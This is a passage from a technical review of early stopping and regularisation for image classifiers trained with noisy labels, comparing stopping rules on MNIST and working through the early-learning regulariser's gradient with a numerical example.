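Across many convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, susceptibility correlated at 0.88 with accuracy on the wrong training labels. This supports using it to compare networks, but is weaker evidence for using it to decide when to stop training. Susceptibility has no natural threshold or turning point, and it reacts slowly when memorisation begins because it averages over all earlier epochs. A low value can also mean that a network has learned very little.

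Forouzesh and colleagues therefore choose networks that combine low susceptibility with high training accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, these networks averaged 76.2% test accuracy. Choosing networks by their separate accuracies on the clean and mislabelled training images, which requires the true labels, gave 77.9%.

### Stopping rules compared on MNIST

Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules on their MNIST runs, but did not include susceptibility. They used half of the test images for validation and the other half to measure the result. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each rule lost relative to the best epoch. The loss-plateau rule stops when the training loss has fallen by less than 1% over five epochs. The complexity rule stops at the peak of mean statistical complexity, which is entropy multiplied by distance from the uniform output.

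| Stopping rule | No noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final epoch (200) | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Loss plateau | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Complexity peak | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Noisy validation, 5,000 images | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Noisy validation, 1,000 images | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Noisy validation, 500 images | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
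| Label Wave, k = 1, p = 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Label Wave, k = 3, p = 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Stopping training when the training loss levels off is hardly better than not stopping at all, because the loss keeps falling while the network memorises the wrong labels.

The complexity rule fails at 60% and 80% noise because complexity peaks during memorisation at those noise levels. At 20% noise, a network that has learned only the classes has a complexity of 0.247, close to the maximum, so any further confidence lowers it. At 60% noise, such a network has a complexity of only 0.096, which keeps rising as the network becomes more confident by fitting wrong labels.

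Noisy validation and Label Wave both stopped within about four points of the best epoch's accuracy, and within one point at noise rates up to 60%. The comparison slightly favours noisy validation, because its images came from the test set, which left all 60,000 training images for training. Label Wave's window k matters at 80% noise, where accuracy falls quickly after its peak. There, Label Wave stopped 1.1 points below the best epoch with k = 1, 3.0 with k = 3 and 5.6 with k = 5. Patience made no difference at noise rates from 20% to 80%. Without noise, a patience of 3, 5 or 10 gave median stopping epochs of 12, 19 and 37, but accuracy was nearly constant over those epochs.

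The ranking held in the exploratory runs with Fashion-MNIST, pair-flip noise and other training procedures. Averaged over noise rates, noisy validation with 1,000 images and Label Wave with k = 1 lost 0.3 to 2.0 points. The complexity rule lost 19 to 26 points under symmetric noise and 4 to 5 under pair-flip noise.

The loss detects wrong labels best early in training, so a good stopping point for accuracy is also a good time to measure it. Prediction variance detects them only if the network switches to predicting the wrong label, which early stopping prevents. Someone who wants both an accurate network and a variance score would have to save the early network and continue training a copy.

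### Training on without memorising

Early stopping also keeps the network from learning hard clean examples. Song and colleagues therefore resume training after the stop, using only examples whose given label matches most of the network's recent predictions. They update this set as training continues, so hard clean examples can join it later. A mislabelled example would be in the set from the beginning if the network already predicted its wrong label consistently before the stop.

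Liu and colleagues, who proved the early-learning theorem for linear classifiers, keep every example and change the loss instead. Their early-learning regulariser uses a target t for each example, which is a running average of the network's own past outputs p:

t ← βt + (1 − β)p.

With β = 0.9, each new output moves the target a tenth of the way. They then minimise

cross-entropy + (λ/n) Σᵢ ln(1 − pᵢ · tᵢ),

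where pᵢ · tᵢ multiplies the two lists class by class and adds up the products. The second term falls as the output agrees more with the target, so it rewards the network for keeping to its earlier predictions. Since those come from the early-learning phase, they usually favour the true class, even for mislabelled examples.

The gradient with respect to the class scores changes from p − y to p − y + λg, where

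g_c = p_c (p · t − t_c)/(1 − p · t).

The entry for class c is negative when the target's probability for c exceeds p · t, which is the average of the target's probabilities weighted by the output. A negative entry means that training raises the score. Suppose the network gives a picture of a dog 0.90 for "dog" and 0.05 each for "cat" and "fish", and the target is the same. Then p · t is 0.815, and g is −0.41 for "dog" and 0.21 for each of the others. With λ = 3:

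| Contribution to the gradient | "dog" | "cat" | "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, given label "dog" | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy, given label "cat" | 0.90 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Regulariser, either label | −1.24 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total, given label "dog" | −1.34 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Total, given label "cat" | −0.34 | −0.33 | 0.67 |

For the clean image, the regulariser's gradient has the same sign as the cross-entropy gradient. This keeps the total gradient large, so the wrong labels do not come to dominate training. For the mislabelled image, the two gradients have opposite signs, so the scores of "dog" and "cat" rise by nearly the same amount and "dog" keeps its lead. A smaller λ would let "cat" catch up.

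Liu and colleagues tested the regulariser on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels redrawn (36% wrong). A ResNet-34 reached 89.2% test accuracy with it and 81.9% with cross-entropy alone. With 80% redrawn (72% wrong), the figures were 73.9% and 53.8%. The cross-entropy figures came from an earlier paper that used the same architecture. In Liu and colleagues' plots, the regularised network kept learning from the clean labels and did not go on to memorise the wrong ones.

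This changes the curves used to detect wrong labels. If the prediction for a dog mislabelled as "cat" never moves to "cat", its entropy should not rise and then fall, and its prediction variance stays low. The regulariser also keeps pushing the network towards greater confidence in its target, so entropy should fall for both clean and mislabelled images. By contrast, the loss on the given label should stay high for mislabelled images throughout training, so scores based on it would depend less on the choice of stopping epoch.

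The regulariser can also keep the network from learning hard examples that are labelled correctly. If the network gives a correctly labelled husky 0.90 for "wolf" and 0.05 for "husky", the arithmetic is the same as for the dog labelled "cat", and the regulariser holds the prediction at "wolf". Ordinary training would eventually fit the label "husky" and lower the loss. With the regulariser, the loss may stay as high as for a mislabelled image, unless the network learns the difference from other huskies in the training set. Liu and colleagues evaluated the regulariser by test accuracy, which doesn't show how often this happens.
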